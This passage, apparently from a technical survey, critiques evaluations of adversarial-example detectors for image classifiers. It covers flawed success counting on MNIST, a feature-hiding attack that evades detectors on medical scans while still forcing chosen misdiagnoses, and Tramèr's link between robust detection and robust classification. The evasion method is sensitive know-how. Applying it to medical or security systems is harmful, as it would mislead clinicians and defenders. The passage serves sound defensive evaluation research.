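The way the experiment counted successes weakens the 94.0% on MNIST as evidence of robustness. A failed adaptive attack could leave the images unaltered, and the experiment counted a success for the detector whenever it flagged an image or the classifier labelled the image correctly. If the attack fails on nine images out of ten and the detector misses every successful one, the nine failures still count as successes for the detector. It then scores 90% on the attacked images, 90% on the clean ones and 90% overall.

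The other MNIST results suggest that something like this happened. The trained classifier scored 50.5% when the Carlini-Wagner attack ignored it and 99.0% when the attack took it into account. LRD on image statistics rose from 65.5% to 98.3%, and LRD on hidden units from 89.4% to 94.0%. Knowing about the detector cannot make an attacker's best attack weaker, because the attacker can still use the one that ignores the detector. The adaptive attack probably failed to find images that met both conditions, and the experiment did not try simpler attacks in those cases.

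A failed attack still benefits the defender, and MNIST seems harder to attack in this way, as Carlini and Wagner also found. But their attack evaded kernel density detection on MNIST with an average perturbation of 3.81, well within the budget of 5. Although the networks differed and the two results are not directly comparable, a better attack might well have reduced the 94.0%.

The same caution applies to image statistics, which seemed to withstand the attack better than hidden units on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. BRISQUE includes steps that do not change smoothly with the pixels, which can weaken a gradient-based attack. The 79.2% for whitening on CIFAR-10 conflicts with the 2017 finding that the method did not work there at all. These figures are therefore weak evidence that a defender should prefer the input space.

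### Hiding attacks on medical scans

Medical images provide a clearer test because ordinary attacks on them are unusually easy to detect in hidden features. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) explained why, then tested whether an attacker could make them harder to detect.

Their explanation starts with a classifier that has two classes. Let $h$ be the features in the last hidden layer, $y$ the true class and $t$ the wrong class that the attacker wants. The attacker's loss $J$ falls as the probability $p_t$ of the wrong class rises, and its gradient is

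$$\nabla_h J = (1 - p_t)(w_y - w_t),$$

where $w_y$ and $w_t$ are again the final layer's weights for the two classes. The factor $1 - p_t$ changes from step to step, but the difference between the weights does not. Every step therefore tries to push the features in the same direction, towards $w_t - w_y$. PGD uses only the signs of the pixel gradients, so its steps also stay the same size when $p_t$ is already close to 1. This fits the earlier suggestion that LOF detects PGD because the attack overshoots.

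The earlier layers limit how closely the features can follow this direction. Yao and colleagues measured the actual movements and found them similar across steps and across several attacks. With more than two classes, the argument covers only features whose weight is larger for the wrong class than for any other.

The overshoot results from the attacker's objective, which the attacker can change. Yao and colleagues modelled where clean images of the target class lie in each layer, and added a term to the objective that drew the features towards those regions. The table shows detection rates (%) at a 10% false positive rate, first for ordinary PGD and then for PGD with the added term. Neither attack changed any pixel value by more than 1/256.

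| Detector | Retina photographs | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 98.6 → 13.2 | 100 → 50.5 | 100 → 23.1 |
| LID | 98.6 → 35.5 | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 23.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |

The attack still produced the wrong diagnosis the attacker chose in 99.5% of retina photographs, 90.9% of X-rays and all brain scans. It did not use the details of any particular detector, so a single set of images evaded all three detectors.

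For the X-rays and brain scans, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell to 0%, meaning every attacked image looked more normal than every clean one. A defender could respond by flagging images that seem too typical, but the attacker could then stop altering the image a little earlier. Kernel density and LID kept more of their power, probably because the added term closely resembles a Mahalanobis distance. When Yao and colleagues aimed an attack at kernel density instead, kernel density's AUROC on retina photographs fell to 51.6%, while LID's stayed at 90.9%. The study didn't include LOF. Because a detector tends to do worst against an attack designed for it, the results for kernel density and LID may overstate how well LOF would do against an attack aimed at it.

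Medical networks may be a particularly easy target. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues found that small perturbations could change the features of medical images much more than those of natural photographs. They argue that this sensitivity explains both why adversarial medical images are easy to detect and why attackers can easily evade detection.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/256, the added term lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance only from 91.4% to 82.7%, and that of LID from 80.8% to 58.7%. The AUROC of kernel density fell from 76.4% to 30.1%, a larger drop than on chest X-rays, so a density score is not reliably robust on natural images either. Doubling the budget made the ordinary attack easier to detect, because it could overshoot further, and the hidden attack harder to detect, because it could blend in better.

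An attacker without the classifier's weights had more difficulty. Yao and colleagues trained a substitute network, attacked it, and used the resulting images against the original classifier. On retina photographs with a budget of 4/256, the added term reduced the AUROC of kernel density from 98.7% to 78.0%, but also the attack's success rate from 83.2% to 68.2%.

### When evasion has a price

The best argument for detectors is that they can be useful even when attackers evade them, as long as evasion makes the attacks less successful. Matsumura and colleagues found this effect with DSVDD-VAE, their system for CIFAR-10. It compresses each image with an autoencoder and flags the image if the compressed code is too far from every class centre or the reconstruction is poor. The classifier receives the reconstruction instead of the original image, and reconstructing the image can remove part of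 an adversarial perturbation.

The table shows the results for PGD with a budget of 8/255. The defence succeeds if the system flags the image or labels it correctly. The false positive rate was 9.2%.

| What the attacker takes into account | Labelled correctly (%) | Flagged (%) | Defended in total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier only | 68.3 | 11.1 | 79.3 |
| The classifier and the autoencoder | 0.2 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
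| The classifier, the autoencoder and the anomaly score | 38.4 | 16.0 | 54.4 |

When the attacker also tried to avoid detection, the share of flagged images roughly halved, but the classifier labelled 38.4% of the images correctly instead of 0.2%. Matsumura and colleagues attribute this to conflicting demands on the attacker, who has to move an image out of its class to change the label but keep it close to a class centre to keep the anomaly score low.

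The two demands don't have to conflict, since an image at the centre of a wrong class would satisfy both. A longer or better-designed search might find more such images. The attacker can also use the second strategy of ignoring the score, which was the most successful attack in the study. The defence should therefore get credit for only 30.28% of cases, not 54.37%. A stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of about 1%, reduced the figure to 20.13%.

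The table also shows why detection should be separated from correct labelling. Against an attacker who considered only the classifier, the system defended 79.3% of images. It flagged only 11.1% of them, barely more than the 9.2% of clean images it flagged, so nearly all of the protection came from the reconstruction.

Kaul and colleagues make a stronger claim for their detector, which compares an image's neighbours among hidden features with its neighbours among coarsely rounded pixels. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether its value is rounded up or down to a nearby prime number. Against two adaptive attacks designed to make the two sets of neighbours agree, the detector still caught 84% to 90% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small grey images.

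The attackers in this test knew the design but not the secret bits, so they had to guess how the rounding would turn out. The test therefore does not show what would happen if the bits leaked or if an attacker could infer them from the detector's responses. The design has an advantage over LOF on hidden features alone, because the attacker has to control two descriptions of the image at once. But the detector's inventors ran both attacks, and the failed first attack on Feinman and colleagues' random-unit detector is a reason to wait for attempts by others.

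### What a robust detector would imply

Testing a detector against individual attacks cannot prove that it is robust. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at $\epsilon$ can be turned into a slow classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$, so claiming that a detector is robust implies that such a classifier exists. The proof makes no assumption about how the detector works, so it applies to LOF on hidden features, LOF on pixels and any combination of the two.

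The factor of two also appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, because the result is neither codeword. But the receiver can recover the right message by choosing the closer codeword only if noise flipped just one bit. In the proof, clean images correspond to codewords and perturbations to noise.

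Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image $x$ to $\hat{x}$, at a distance of at most $\epsilon$, and the detector accepts $\hat{x}$. The point halfway between them lies within $\epsilon/2$ of both. It must have the same label as $\hat{x}$, because the detector accepted $\hat{x}$, and the same label as $x$, because the classifier is robust there. The label of $\hat{x}$ is therefore correct.

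The detector from this second construction also rejects a clean image if the classifier is not robust around it. The record classifier that Tramèr used for comparison has about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 on CIFAR-10. It would give a detector with about 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, but that detector would also reject or mislabel about 21% of clean images.

DSVDD-VAE's 30% at 8/255 would imply a classifier with at most about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is entirely plausible. A system with 84% robust accuracy at 8/255 would imply 84% at 4/255, which is higher than the record given above. The detection rates of Kaul and colleagues come from two particular attacks, so they are not a claim of 84% robust accuracy. Reading them as a general guarantee would mean assuming a major advance in robust classification.

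For defences with mathematical guarantees, detecting adversarial images seems about as hard in practice as classifying them correctly. Tramèr compared a certified detector for CIFAR-10 with the slow detector that the proof builds from the best certified classifier. The two detectors' guaranteed error rates were within 3 percentage points of each other.

The constructed classifier must search for a nearby image that the detector accepts, and for a deep network no practical method is guaranteed to complete this search. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast, robust detector for a task on which no fast classifier is robust. Some theoretical work describes artificial tasks where learning a robust classifier would require breaking standard cryptography, but Tramèr notes that the proof does not show that learning a robust detector is also this hard.

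Tramèr doubts that defenders can exploit this gap. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and research at the time suggested that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Nobody then knew how to make a classifier more robust just by letting it run slowly. If researchers find a way, a strong detection result will no longer imply a surprising advance in classification, so the argument will be a weaker reason to doubt the result.
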